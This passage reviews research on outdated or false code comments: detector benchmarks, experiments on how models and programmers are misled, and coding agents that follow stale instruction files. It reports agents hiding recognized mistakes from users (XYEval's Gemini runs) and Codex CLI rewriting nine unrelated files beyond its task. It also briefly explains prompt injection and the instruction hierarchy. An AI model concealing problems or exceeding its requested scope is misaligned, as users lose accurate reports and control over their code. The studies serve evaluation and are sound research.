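C4RLLaMA, CCISolver and CARL-CCI were all trained on Panthaplackel and colleagues' dataset or the cleaned version of it. A program had labeled the examples. For each edit to a method, it paired the old comment with the new code. It labeled the pair inconsistent if the developer had changed the comment in the same commit, on the assumption that the edit had made the old comment false, and consistent otherwise.

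Developers also edit comments that are true. Rong and colleagues print a training example in which the "inconsistent" comment is "Parses the given JSON and returns ether a JSONObject or a JSONArry". The correction changes only the spelling. For CCISolver, two researchers read 600 pairs labeled inconsistent and found that 274 (46%) were not. In 219 of those, the developer had only added or removed information. For instance, one developer had shortened "Removes the account with the primary key from the database" by leaving out the primary key.

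The opposite mistake is more awkward because it affects the comments the tools are meant to catch. If a developer forgot to update a comment, the dataset labels the outdated comment as correct. Panthaplackel and colleagues checked a sample by hand and, according to Xu and colleagues, found wrong labels on 8% to 12% of the pairs labeled consistent.

CCISolver's cleaned dataset keeps a code-comment pair labeled inconsistent only if at least two of three language models agree. This should remove most spelling corrections. It probably also removes subtle contradictions that the models missed, so the higher scores on the cleaned data may partly reflect easier examples.

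The inconsistent pairs are also artificial, because the old comment and the new code never appeared together in the project. Xu and colleagues tested whether this matters by running C4RLLaMA on their 500 Java functions with their actual documentation. C4RLLaMA flagged all 500 as inconsistent. The researchers checked a sample of 50 and estimated its precision at 8%, compared with 83% on Panthaplackel's data.

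Artificially balancing a dataset can hide this kind of failure. Far more edits leave a comment unchanged than change it, so Panthaplackel and colleagues discarded consistent examples until half the dataset was inconsistent. On that dataset, a tool that flags every comment has a precision of 50% and a recall of 100%, so its F1 is 2 × 0.5 × 1 / 1.5, or about 67%. GPT-3.5 got this score in Rong and colleagues' just-in-time test by flagging every comment. Panthaplackel and colleagues' post hoc networks had F1 scores of 66% to 67%, so by that measure they were no better than flagging everything, although their accuracy shows that they had learned something.

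### Testing comments that models wrote

Detectors are also useful for checking comments written by language models. Kang, Milliken and Yoo (2024), in *Identifying Inaccurate Descriptions in LLM-generated Code Comments via Test Execution*, had three models describe 180 Java methods and compared the 540 resulting comments with the code and with the developers' own comments. At least half of StarCoder's comments contained a false statement, as did a third of GPT-3's and about a fifth of GPT-4's. These models are now old, so the rates are weak evidence about current ones.

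Some mistakes came from code the model wasn't given, such as the contents of an object that the method returned. Others contradicted code it had been given. For example, one method returned a special "not a number" value when an argument was zero or negative, but the model wrote that the method raised an error.

Kang and colleagues then tried nine existing techniques on 141 of the GPT-3 comments. The techniques included DocChecker, Panthaplackel's post hoc network, and asking GPT-3 whether the comment matched the code. None gave significantly different scores to accurate and inaccurate comments. With only 141 comments, the experiment could have missed a weak relationship between scores and accuracy, but a technique with such a weak relationship would be little use as a filter.

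The researchers had more success by running the code. They gave GPT-3 the comment and the method's heading, but not its body, and asked for tests of what the comment described. An accurate comment should lead to more passing tests. Suppose, for illustration, that a test passes 90% of the time if the comment is accurate and 80% of the time if it isn't. Each pass then multiplies the odds that the comment is accurate by 0.9/0.8 = 1.125, and each failure multiplies them by 0.1/0.2 = 0.5. One failure therefore cancels out about six passes. Kang and colleagues express this as a score,

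score = passes − w × failures

where w is the number of passes that one failure cancels. The score worked best when w was above 10. This makes sense because a long comment with one false sentence can still produce many passing tests.

The score was clearly related to accuracy, though not closely enough to rely on. One cutoff would have removed 46% of the comments that misdescribed behavior, but also 28% of the accurate ones. A test might have failed because the comment was false or just because the model had written a bad test.

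### How CASCADE checks its own tests

Kiecker, Sparka and colleagues (2026), in *CASCADE*, try to separate these two explanations by having the model write new code as well as tests. Their tool works in three steps:

1. A language model lists the behaviors that the documentation describes and writes a test for each. CASCADE runs the tests on the existing code. If they all pass, or if they still don't compile after three attempts at repair, it reports nothing.
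2. If a test fails, the model writes the function again from its documentation, without seeing the old body.
3. CASCADE runs the same tests on the new code and compares the results.

| Old code | New code | How CASCADE treats the test |
|---|---|---|
| Passes | Passes | No sign of a conflict |
| Fails | Fails | The test is probably wrong, so CASCADE ignores it |
| Fails | Passes | Evidence of an inconsistency |
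| Passes | Fails | The new code is probably wrong, so CASCADE reports nothing for this function |

CASCADE reports an inconsistency only if at least one test fails on the old code and passes on the new, and no test does the reverse.

One of the inconsistencies it found was in startsWithAny, a method in Apache's commons-lang library that checks whether a text begins with any of several prefixes. The method distinguished between capital and small letters but was documented as ignoring the difference. The mistake was hard to spot by reading because the comparison happens several calls deeper in the program. Kiecker and colleagues think someone copied the wording from a similar method. When they asked GPT-4.1-mini directly whether the method contained an inconsistency, it usually answered no.

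A test written from the documentation would check that startsWithAny("HELLO world!", "hell") returns true. The old code returns false, so the test fails. New code written from the same documentation ignores case and passes. CASCADE would therefore report an inconsistency, unless another test passed on the old code and failed on the new code.

That condition can also suppress a correct report. Kiecker and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a model that wrongly requires the text to begin with *all* the prefixes, and so writes a test expecting false for "Hello world!" with the prefixes "h", "he" and "world". The test passes on the old code, which distinguishes "H" from "h", finds no match and returns false. It fails on the new code, which finds a match. This one bad test would lead CASCADE to treat the new code as wrong and miss the real mistake. Kiecker and colleagues write instead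 that the test would fail on both versions and that CASCADE would ignore it.

### CASCADE's precision and recall

To build a benchmark, Kiecker and colleagues searched 4,474 commits that mentioned Javadoc, the standard format for Java documentation, for methods whose false descriptions a developer had corrected without changing the code. They found 107 such methods and got 71 of them to run. These 71, with their original descriptions, became the inconsistent examples. The 814 consistent examples were the same 71 methods with their corrected descriptions and 743 other methods from the same classes.

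The researchers ran CASCADE with GPT-4.1-mini and compared it with other tools, first on equal numbers of consistent and inconsistent examples and then on a set where one example in ten was inconsistent. The ranges cover different ways of running each tool.

| Tool | Precision, half inconsistent | Precision, one in ten inconsistent | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| CASCADE | 88% | 39% | 21% |
| GPT-4.1-mini, asked directly | 53–59% | 10–20% | 29–67% |
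| C4RLLaMA | 45–53% | 12–13% | 31–41% |
| DocChecker | 48–49% | 8–10% | 77–96% |

A tool that flagged methods at random would have a precision of 50% in the first column and 10% in the second, so C4RLLaMA and DocChecker did little better than chance. When C4RLLaMA checked a whole block of documentation at once, it flagged 37% of the correct descriptions and only 31% of the false ones.

CASCADE's precision fell from 88% to 39% although the tool had not changed. It finds 21% of false descriptions and wrongly flags about 4% of true ones. If 100 of 1,000 methods had false documentation, it would find 21 of them and raise about 34 false alarms. If only 10 did, it would find two and raise about 38 false alarms, for a precision of about 5%. Xu and colleagues' estimate of at least 11% suggests one in ten is a reasonable assumption for popular projects, but a well-kept project could have far fewer.

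Rewriting the code removed most of the false alarms, but also many correct reports. On the balanced examples, tests alone found 41 inconsistencies and raised 27 false alarms, while the full method found 15 and raised two. In both false alarms, the documentation had left a detail unspecified, and the model had made the same wrong guess in the test and in the new code. The test and the new code aren't independent evidence if the same model writes both, just as several callers copied from one original aren't.

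Some of the other false alarms may have been real inconsistencies. Kiecker and colleagues assumed that the 743 extra methods had correct documentation because a developer had fixed another method in the same class and left them alone. If 11% of them were inconsistent, as in Xu and colleagues' sample, about 80 would be mislabeled.

The 71 inconsistent examples are also biased, because Kiecker and colleagues selected only cases in which a developer had corrected the documentation. A tool that always attributed the inconsistency to the documentation would always be right. The researchers acknowledge this bias. The benchmark also leaves out mistakes that nobody noticed. The corrections date from 2004 to 2024, so a language model may have seen the corrected versions during training.

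### Whether developers changed the code or the documentation

Kiecker and colleagues also ran earlier versions of CASCADE on current projects in Java, C# and Rust, mostly with an older model. They checked 34 projects and give detailed counts for nine. In those nine, CASCADE flagged 74 of 7,756 functions, and the researchers judged 30 of the flags correct, a precision of 41%. They considered 17 of the 30 too minor to pass on and reported the other 13 to the projects' developers. Ten have since been fixed.

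These cases avoid the bias in the benchmark, since nobody had yet decided which side to correct. Kiecker and colleagues don't break down all ten fixes, but the three they describe include both kinds:

- In startsWithAny, the developers changed one word of the documentation and left the code alone.
- In Bogus, a C# library that generates test data, the code was wrong. According to the documentation, a method called ULong could return any whole number between a given minimum and maximum. But the code rounded very large numbers, so the method crashed when the minimum was close to the largest value it could handle.
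- In RustQuant, a finance library, the documentation was incomplete. It described a function called set_value as setting a value, but didn't mention that the function returned the difference between the new value and the old one. CASCADE's tests had assumed that it would return the new value.

The RustQuant report led to better documentation, but DocPrism is designed to discard reports like it, where the documentation only leaves something out. A tool that reported every omission would flag nearly every function, so each design gives up some useful reports.

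### Why a detector can't tell which side is wrong

C4RLLaMA and CCISolver repair an inconsistency by rewriting the comment, on the assumption that the code is right. Xu and colleagues reject this assumption, arguing that a tool cannot determine whether the error is in the code or the comment.

One example is a function in Hoppscotch, a TypeScript project, that counts a team's top-level collections. According to its documentation, it returns the highest position number plus one, but the code doesn't add the one. If the numbering starts at 0, the code is wrong, because it would return 2 for three collections at positions 0, 1 and 2. If the numbering starts at 1, the documentation is wrong. Neither the function nor its documentation shows where the numbering starts.

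A tool that can search the whole project could learn more from the code that assigns the numbers, so "cannot know" is too strong for such a tool. iComment used other callers as evidence in this way. But sometimes no code in the project contains the answer. In the shipping example, the comment was right and the code wrongly charged for orders of exactly 50. CASCADE would probably report this in the same way as startsWithAny, because a test written from the comment fails on the old code and passes on the new code. Only the people who run the shop know that this time the code has to change.

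A repair tool that assumed the code was correct would rewrite the comment as "Orders over 50 ship free." The comment would then match the code and the generated test that expects a charge of 5, but the program would no longer contain a record of what the shop had decided.

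## How programmers and language models read misleading comments

A false comment does little harm if readers check the code and notice the conflict. In a short function, they can do this without a detection tool, because the comment and the code are only a few lines apart. Experiments suggest that programmers and language models still miss many false claims about code in front of them, although some newer models are rarely misled.

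### Predicting what a program returns

CodeCrash, a benchmark from 2025, measures whether models follow the code or the text around it. Each of its 1,279 questions gives a model a short program and an input and asks for the output. The researchers added false text that didn't change how the program behaved, then compared the models' accuracy with and without it. They used three kinds:

- comments that misdescribe the code
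- print statements that display false messages
- comments that give a plausible but wrong hint about the answer

In the shipping function, for example, the first kind might be "The total has no effect on the charge." The third might be a hint that the shipping charge on an order of 60 is 5, when the function returns 0.

The researchers also altered the code without changing what it did, by renaming variables, rewriting conditions and adding useless lines. The table shows how much accuracy fell on average across 17 models.

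| What the researchers changed | Model answers at once | Model reasons step by step |
|---|---|---|
| Added false comments | 24.1% | 14.9% |
| Added false print statements | 23.6% | 19.6% |
| Added wrong hints | 19.7% | 6.2% |
| Altered the code only | 24.6% | 14.6% |

These falls are relative. A model that had answered 60 of 100 questions correctly would answer about 46 correctly after a fall of 24%.

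CodeCrash's main result is an average fall in performance of 23.2%, but half the weight in that average comes from altered code that contained no false text. Altering the code hurt performance about as much as adding false comments did, so part of the problem was probably that the models were bad at tracing programs and any added difficulty led to more errors.

A test in which researchers told models to ignore comments provides better evidence that models rely on them. Without reasoning first, GPT-4o answered 65% of questions from LiveCodeBench correctly, but only 46% when the programs contained false comments. It still scored 46% when told to ignore the comments. DeepSeek-V3, reasoning step by step, fell from 92% to 70% with false comments and recovered to 82% with the instruction.

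Step-by-step reasoning helped most against wrong hints, probably because a model that works through the code has its own answer to compare with the hint. It helped less against misleading print statements, because models often worked the false messages into their reasoning.

More reasoning didn't always help. With wrong hints, the accuracy of OpenAI's o3-mini on the LiveCodeBench questions fell by 20 percentage points at its low reasoning setting and 28 at its high one. DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B lost about two points at most, but their reasoning was roughly twice as long or longer. In one case QwQ-32B reached the correct answer, reconsidered it because of the hint, and ended up writing "Hmm" more than 12,000 times.

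False comments did no harm on average when models had to find an input that would produce a given output. Accuracy rose by 4% when they answered at once. Several inputs can be correct in this task, and the researchers think the false comments led models to skip code they didn't need to understand.

### Results for newer models

In *TREAT*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) repeated the output test on 16 models, using problems from two programming practice sites. The table shows six of the models, all of which reasoned before answering except GPT-4.1.

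| Model | Correct on unaltered programs | Change with false comments | Change with wrong hints |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 99.5% | 0.0% | −0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100.0% | −0.5% | −1.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 94.7% | −2.5% | −7.6% |
| o4-mini | 99.0% | −13.6% | −6.8% |
| Qwen3-235B | 97.6% | −27.6% | −8.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.8% | −30.5% | −20.7% |

False comments lowered accuracy by an average of 7% for the seven reasoning models and 23% for the other nine. In their text, Gao and colleagues give the overall average as 20.0% and call it the largest drop from any kind of change they tested. Their table gives 16.0%, slightly less than the 16.5% for print statements, and the results for individual models agree with the table.

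GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro are more than a year old, so the large drops in accuracy in CodeCrash are a poor guide to the best current models. But a model that can trace a program can still be misled by its comments. Qwen3-235B answered almost 98% of the unaltered questions correctly, yet false comments reduced its accuracy by more than a quarter.

Irrelevant names can also make newer models less accurate. In *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?*, Spiess, Devanbu and Barr (2026) replaced the names in programs from CruxEval, one of CodeCrash's two sources, with common but irrelevant ones. GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 99% to about 76%, while Gemini 3 Pro's fell by one percentage point.

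GPT-5.2 may have been relying on names, which state intent much as comments do. But its accuracy fell just as far when the researchers changed only the structure of the code, and it fell to 80% when they changed only the inputs. It may instead have known the original questions from training.

In all these tests, the model has to work out the result without running the program. *Code Understanding is a Bottleneck for Coding Agents* (Balepur, Tomlinson and Schnabel, 2026) compared how well models with and without tools traced calculations of up to 200 steps. Models without tools became less accurate as the calculations grew longer, but agents that could run code stayed almost perfect.

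The programs in that study contained no planted false comments, but an agent that runs a function can see what it returns without relying on a comment. Tools helped less when agents had to merge the shared logic of two classes while preserving their differences. Accuracy fell on larger versions of this task, and Balepur and colleagues suggest this was partly because the agents relied too much on names.

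### How programmers judge assertions

Text can mislead programmers too, especially when it is incomplete. *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman and Murali, 2026) reports an experiment in which 86 Python programmers saw short functions with their documentation. For each function, they also saw an assertion that a model had written about its result, and had to decide whether the assertion was right, assuming that the function was correct.

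Some assertions also had an explanatory comment. The comment could match the assertion exactly, add requirements, omit some, or both add and omit requirements. For example, one assertion required a list to be sorted, to have no duplicates, and to contain only items found in both of two other lists. The incomplete comment, which the researchers call under-specified, omitted the rule about duplicates.

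The programmers recognized 74% of the correct assertions as correct but only 49% of the incorrect ones as incorrect. They were about equally confident whether they were right or wrong.

One incorrect assertion required the function to return an item twice if it appeared twice in the first list, but the function correctly returned it once. Only 10% of the programmers who saw this assertion noticed the mistake, while 92% of those who saw the correct assertion for the same function accepted it.

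Comments didn't improve accuracy overall, though the researchers had predicted they would. Programmers judged 54% of assertions correctly with an under-specified comment and 63% with no comment. That difference may be due to chance, but accuracy was significantly lower with under-specified comments than with exact ones. Average confidence was 4.25 out of 5 with an under-specified comment and 3.99 with no comment.

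The evidence that under-specified comments reduce accuracy is modest. The result was only just significant (p = 0.037), and the researchers didn't correct for multiple comparisons. Every participant also had the function's documentation, so the experiment measured the effect of adding a second explanation and didn't test programmers who had only the code.

Ten other programmers thought aloud as they worked. In 31 of 50 cases they read the English text first and then used the code to confirm their understanding. They often compared an assertion with the documentation one condition at a time. This may explain why incomplete comments are risky, since everything they mention can match the assertion and the reader has to notice what is missing.

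### Comments that help models fix bugs

In the output tests, the code always determines the correct answer, because the question is what the code does. A model that trusted the comment on the faulty shipping function would answer that it returns 0 for an order of 50, which is wrong. But if the task were to fix the function, trusting the comment would lead the model to the bug.

In *On the Impact of Code Comments for Automated Bug-Fixing*, Vitale, Scalabrino and Guglielmi (2026) trained two small models on more than 90,000 pairs of faulty and corrected Java methods, with or without comments. They then counted how often each model's fix was identical to the developer's.

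| Model and training | Fixes without comments | Fixes with comments |
|---|---|---|
| CodeT5+, trained without comments | 3.3% | 3.7% |
| CodeT5+, trained with comments | 2.8% | 9.8% |
| DeepSeek-Coder, trained without comments | 5.6% | 7.9% |
| DeepSeek-Coder, trained with comments | 5.1% | 12.8% |

Comments roughly doubled or tripled the success rates of models trained to use them. They also raised the success rate of GPT-4.1, which had no special training for the task, from 6.1% to 8.6%. The rates are low partly because a correct fix with different wording didn't count.

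But these comments were unusually informative. GPT-3.5 had written them after seeing the corrected method, so they could reveal part of the answer. Vitale and colleagues chose this setup to represent well-documented code. When GPT-3.5 wrote the comments from the faulty method, the models did no better than without comments, or slightly worse. Like the generated test in the shipping example, those comments only repeated what the faulty code did.

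A model may follow a comment closely enough to produce a wrong fix. In one case, the comment mentioned catching exceptions "to set in the event", and the model's fix wrongly stored an answer in the event. When the researchers deleted that part of the comment, the model produced the correct fix.

### Comments that help models write code

A comment can also guide a model before any code exists. In *Talking to Itself While Coding*, Pan, Sun and colleagues (2026) had three strong models solve programming problems and begin each solution with comments describing the approach. The researchers gave only the comments to four weaker models, which had to write the program.

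When the strong model's own solution had passed the tests, its comments raised the weaker models' success rate by an average of 17.2 percentage points. Comments written for a different problem lowered it by 20.8 points.

The weaker models sometimes followed the irrelevant comments into the wrong solution, but most of the drop in success may have come from putting irrelevant text at the start of the answer, whatever it said. Random text of the same length lowered success by 17.9 points.

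A better test of trust used the same problems but introduced one error into each correct comment, such as the wrong algorithm name or a wrong key step. This changed about two in ten lines on average.

| Model | Success without added comments | With correct comments | With one mistake in the comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-E4B | 71.3% | 85.2% | 74.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 53.6% | 70.8% | 48.2% |
| Seed-Coder-8B | 43.9% | 58.3% | 41.9% |
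| CodeGeeX4-9B | 26.4% | 52.3% | 28.4% |

One mistake removed most or all of the benefit, even though the other lines were still correct. Only Qwen3-8B did significantly worse than without added comments.

Pan and colleagues also found that comments from the strong models' failed solutions had almost no effect. This is only weak evidence that such comments are harmless, because the weaker models could hardly solve those problems even without the comments.

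The benefit came from information the weaker models lacked. When the researchers asked them to write their own comments before the code, only one improved significantly, and it gained about a quarter as much as it had from the strong models' correct comments.

### Agents that follow a user's bad advice

The weaker models had no existing code to compare with the comments. Agents can read the code and run tests, but they still often accept false suggestions from users. *XYEval* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies this as a case of the XY problem, in which someone asks for help with a solution they have in mind instead of the problem itself. For example, a driver bothered by a rattling engine might ask how to install a louder stereo.

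The researchers added a misleading suggestion to each task in six existing benchmarks, such as "I think you need to update sshd_config" when the task required a different change. For the coding tasks, a model wrote the suggestions after seeing the correct solution, so they would be plausible but wrong. The agent still had to solve the original task and was free to reject the suggestion. The table shows the relative change in success on three of the benchmarks.

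| Model | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −10.9% | −30.8% | −46.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | −9.2% | −20.3% | −34.4% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | −10.5% | +2.4% | −20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | −16.1% | −16.2% | −9.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | −20.5% | −16.5% | −24.2% |

A general warning about misleading suggestions reduced Gemini 3.1 Pro's loss on Terminal-Bench from 47% to 18%, but made no difference on SWE-bench Verified. Naming the false suggestion in the warning reduced the loss to 3% on Terminal-Bench and eliminated it on SWE-bench Verified. The model could therefore do most of the tasks, but often couldn't tell which advice to reject.

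Running tests helped agents recover. Even agents instructed to always follow the misleading suggestion solved between 50% and 61% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks, because they could see from the test results that the suggested change hadn't worked.

When agents went along with a suggestion, they did so without examining it in 54% to 89% of cases, depending on the model. But some followed advice they had already recognized as wrong. In a customer service benchmark, three Gemini models noticed the problem in their private reasoning in 92% of runs on average, but in 23% to 34% of those runs they never told the user. Better reading wouldn't have been enough in those cases, because the agents had already found the mistake.

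### What it would cost to ignore comments

Every comment CodeCrash added was false, so a model that ignored comments would do best there. But the same model would lose the benefit of comments in the bug-fixing and code-writing experiments. To tell whether a reader trusts comments too much, researchers need to know how often the comments are right.

The results from Pan and colleagues give a rough idea of the balance. Suppose a share p of comments is correct and the rest were written for a different problem. A weaker model that always reads them changes its success rate by

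17.2p − 20.8(1 − p)

percentage points. This is positive whenever more than 55% of the comments are correct. If 89% are correct, which is about the most that Xu and colleagues' study of popular projects allows, the model gains 13 points.

False comments in real code are rarely about a different problem. The outdated comment in spring-data-mongodb was wrong only because it mentioned DBObject instead of Document. The comments with one wrong step are closer to these real cases, and with them the weaker models did about as well on average as they would have without comments. Reading comments would then help overall even if fewer of them were correct. However, this comparison counts every failure as equally bad, and a missing lock can do far more harm than a failed practice problem.

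The planted comments in CodeCrash and TREAT also differ from those in most projects. Gao and colleagues describe many of them as "manifestly misleading", and CodeCrash found that accuracy fell further as the number of them increased. A single outdated comment would probably do less damage than a program full of false ones, but it might be harder to notice because it was once true and still fits most of the code. These experiments therefore show that false comments can mislead models, but not how often ordinary ones do.

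XYEval has a similar limit because its suggestions were wrong by design. A real user's guess about a bug is sometimes right, so an agent that rejected every guess would lose useful information.

Checking a claim before accepting it can take little time. In Kaufman and Murali's experiment, programmers who caught an incorrect assertion spent an average of 123 seconds on it, while those who accepted it spent 97.

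## What coding agents do when written instructions contradict the code

In experiments from 2026, coding agents that had access to both the code and a written standard nearly always followed the standard when the two disagreed, even though an agent can check most claims about a program in seconds by opening the relevant file. Some pointed out the disagreement to the user and followed the standard anyway.

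### What instruction files are for

A coding agent starts each session with no memory of the project, so developers write instruction files for it to read at the start. Anthropic's Claude Code reads CLAUDE.md, and OpenAI's Codex CLI reads AGENTS.md. These files typically cover how to build and test the project, where its parts are, and which conventions new code should follow.

Some lines in the written instructions describe the project, such as which folder holds the code that answers web requests. Others set rules, such as forbidding code in one folder from importing code from another. As with comments, compilers don't check either kind. A programmer who finds that a folder has moved will probably remember it, but an agent will read the same false line again in its next session.

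### How instruction files go out of date

In *Context Rot in AI-Assisted Software Development*, Treude and Baltes (2026) searched 612 instruction files from 356 repositories for references to code that had disappeared. They used an existing documentation checker to pick out the names of functions, files and other parts of the code. They counted a name as stale if the source code contained it when developers first committed the instruction file but no longer did. In the dagu project, for example, a CLAUDE.md file still mentioned runDAGs, a function that no longer existed.

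The checker flagged 230 of 18,048 names, or 1.3%, but 23.0% of the repositories had at least one. One of the researchers inspected 50 flagged names and judged 32 genuine, 12 false alarms and 6 unclear. The method also misses any name that developers added to the file later. Treude and Baltes therefore treat the 23.0% as a sign that existing tools can find stale references, not as a precise measure of how common those references are.

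A larger study suggests that most statements about where files and folders are located are correct. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (Ghimire and Damian, 2026) checked 41,090 mentions of files and folders in the instruction files of more than 3,000 open-source projects. The researchers' program couldn't find 5.3% of them, but many of those were examples or placeholders. After reading a sample by hand, the researchers estimated that 2.2% were real errors, and slightly more than half of these had been wrong from the start.

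Ghimire and Damian also followed 44,732 mentions that were correct when written, for a median of less than two months. In that time, 2.6% went stale. Developers or their agents corrected or removed 61% of the stale ones, mostly in the same commit that changed the code. The rest had been wrong for a median of 59 days when the study ended. People seem to fix these lines immediately or leave them for a long time, much as they do with comments.

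Agents do some of the maintenance of instruction files themselves. Gao and Chen (2026), in *From Agent Behaviour to Agent-Friendly Documentation*, analyzed 557 recorded sessions and found that instruction files accounted for 35.4% of agents' interactions with documentation. The agents wrote or edited these files 526 times and searched or read them 545 times. These figures exclude the automatic reading at the start of a session, so they understate how much agents rely on the files.

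Gao and Chen saw no case in which an agent explicitly used documentation as a standard for checking code. They could observe only the agents' actions, so an agent may have made such a comparison in its reasoning. In a separate collection of pull requests written by agents, the code changed first in 82.5% of cases where code and documentation first changed in different commits. Documentation may therefore lag briefly behind the code even when a team keeps it up to date.

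### A written standard against working code

In *The Working Set of a Coding Agent*, Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents follow a written standard or the existing code when the two disagree. They put ten engineering rules in a file called STYLE.md, in a project whose existing code broke either four or all ten of them. One rule was to store money as whole cents, while the code used decimal fractions, which can introduce rounding errors. The agent had to write a series of new functions and saw each task only after finishing the previous one, so it couldn't read ahead and solve them all with a single template.

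In all 39 trials, the agents followed STYLE.md wherever the code contradicted it. The rules originally described better practice than the code, so the researchers reversed this in some trials to check whether the agents were using good judgment. The agents still followed STYLE.md, even though doing so introduced rounding errors into the new code.

A second comparison measured how much harm a bad standard does. In all three conditions, each with ten trials, the existing code followed the better practice.

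| Written standard | Decisions that followed the better practice |
|---|---|
| Agrees with the code | 100% |
| None | 33% |
| Prescribes the worse practice | 0% |

Mohammadi and colleagues conclude that deleting an outdated conventions file is better than leaving it. The middle row also shows that agents don't reliably copy the code around them. With no standard to follow, they ignored the project's better example two-thirds of the time. Deleting a bad standard therefore provides only a third of the benefit of a correct one.

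The researchers acknowledge that they can't say why the agents followed STYLE.md over the code. The agents may have treated it as more authoritative, found prose easier to follow than code examples, or been influenced by the order in which they read the two. The researchers mention that in an earlier version of the experiment, each task included an instruction to reread the standard, even after the standard had been removed. If the tasks in the 39 trials included the same instruction, the agents were directly told to consult STYLE.md but not the code.

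### Agents that report the conflict and follow the file

In *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, Xu and Wu (2026) built 40 small Python projects in which the existing code consistently used one convention and the instruction file, which agents load automatically, prescribed another. In one project, the code reported progress with the logging module, but CLAUDE.md told agents to use print. In other projects, the code used print and the file prescribed logging, so an agent's own preference couldn't explain the overall result.

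The agents were Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 5.5, and Codex CLI, running GPT-6 Sol. Each had to add a feature that involved four or five choices between the two conventions, but the request didn't mention conventions. Xu and Wu ran each project twice with each agent, both with and without an extra sentence in the user's personal instruction file, for a total of 320 runs. The sentence told the agent to follow the existing code when it disagreed with the documentation, and to list every disagreement in its final reply.

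Without the sentence, 90.1% of the agents' choices matched the instruction file and 4.2% matched the code. With it, 91.4% matched the code. The table gives the results for each agent.

| | Claude Code, no sentence | Claude Code, with sentence | Codex CLI, no sentence | Codex CLI, with sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choices that matched the code | 7.5% | 94.4% | 0.8% | 88.3% |
| Runs that reported the conflict | 79 of 80 | 80 of 80 | 2 of 80 | 80 of 80 |
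| Runs that rewrote existing code | 0 of 80 | 0 of 80 | 20 of 80 | 0 of 80 |
| Runs that passed the tests | 80 of 80 | 80 of 80 | 63 of 80 | 80 of 80 |

Claude Code almost always noticed the conflict, so careless reading doesn't explain its choices. In one final reply, it treated the code as wrong, listing four existing files that used logging and other conventions "which go against CLAUDE.md."

Codex CLI usually followed AGENTS.md without saying anything. In 20 runs, it also changed the existing code to match, removing a median of 198 lines from nine files. In the kanbanlite project, for example, it replaced the `Column` type with plain text constants, as the file prescribed. The project's tests still tried to import `Column`, so they failed.

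Xu and Wu restored the original tests before running them, so any tests the agent had updated to fit its rewrite didn't count. If the team had wanted to remove Column, the old tests would have failed after a correct change too. The failures therefore show that the agent changed what other code could rely on, but the change was wrong only because Xu and Wu had decided the file was outdated. Even so, the request was for a new feature, not a rewrite of nine files.

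### How the instruction hierarchy could explain this

Xu and Wu attribute their results to training on the instruction hierarchy, which ranks users' messages above tool output. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024) proposed the ranking by analogy with operating systems, which don't give every program full control of the computer. Language models at the time treated every instruction as if it had full privileges, so a model reading a web page might carry out a command that an attacker had hidden there. This is called prompt injection.

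OpenAI now uses four ranks. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, list them as system, developer, user and tool, from highest to lowest, and define how a model should combine them. The model starts with B₀, the set of all possible responses. It then goes down the ranks. If Cᵢ is the set of responses that the instructions at rank i allow, then

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if at least one response is in both sets, and otherwise Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁.

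The model follows a lower-ranked instruction only if it can do so without violating a higher-ranked one. If the system message forbids revealing a PIN and the user asks for it, no response satisfies both, so the model refuses the user's request.

Both coding agents put the instruction file in a user message, while the model receives the existing code as output from a file-reading tool. Claude Code also introduces the instructions by telling the model that "you MUST follow them exactly as written". The line about print therefore ranks as a user's instruction, and the code that uses logging has the lowest rank.

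The formula leads to the same result for a slightly different reason. The instruction to use print rules out every response that uses logging. No other instruction conflicts with it, because a line of code that calls the logging module isn't an instruction to the model. The model should therefore use print. OpenAI (2025) likewise tells its models to obey users and developers except in certain categories, such as harmful requests.

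Under this definition, code can still be good evidence of how a project works. An early version of OpenAI's rules for its models, quoted in thezvi's *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, required them to treat any instructions inside tool output "as information rather than instructions". A model can follow that rule and still conclude from the information that an instruction is out of date. The hierarchy determines only whose instructions count, so the model may still need to work out whether the person who gave an instruction still wants it carried out.

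It doesn't excuse the rewrites either. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* expects agents to fill in missing details themselves "while carefully controlling real-world side effects". An instruction to use text constants could reasonably be read as applying only to the new feature, which would have left nine working files unchanged.

### What the experiment does not isolate

Xu and Wu's experiment shows that agents can follow the code when told to, and that adding a sentence that states an order of priority is enough to change their behavior. The effect didn't depend on the sentence coming last, since both agents put the user's personal file before the project's file. But the experiment doesn't show why the agents had favored the project's file over the code. If they had favored it only because a written rule is easier to follow than a pattern spread over eight modules, the sentence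 would probably have had the same effect.

To test the explanation directly, researchers would have to move the same line to a place with a lower rank, such as an ordinary text file the agent happens to open. If agents still followed the line, its rank couldn't be the reason. Mohammadi and colleagues' experiment came close to this. STYLE.md was an ordinary file in the project, and an agent that opened it would have received it as tool output, just like the code. Agents still followed it over the code every time. The hierarchy can explain that result only if a user's order to consult a document gives the document some of the user's authority.

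Two other details fit the explanation poorly. In choosing how to store money and how to handle configuration, Claude Code followed the file less than half the time, although those lines had the same rank as the others. The published sources that Xu and Wu cite for the training come from OpenAI, while half of their runs used an Anthropic model. Anthropic may train its models similarly, but those sources can't establish that.

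The training described in these sources also involves a different kind of conflict, one between instructions. In Guo and colleagues' tasks, a model has to keep a password secret or answer in a fixed format despite contrary instructions in a lower-ranked message. Training on some conflicts doesn't guarantee good behavior in others. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) reports that existing training sets contain no conflicts between two goals and that models handle those conflicts poorly. Xu and Wu's explanation assumes that a habit learned from conflicts between instructions carries over to conflicts between an instruction and a fact, which is plausible but untested.

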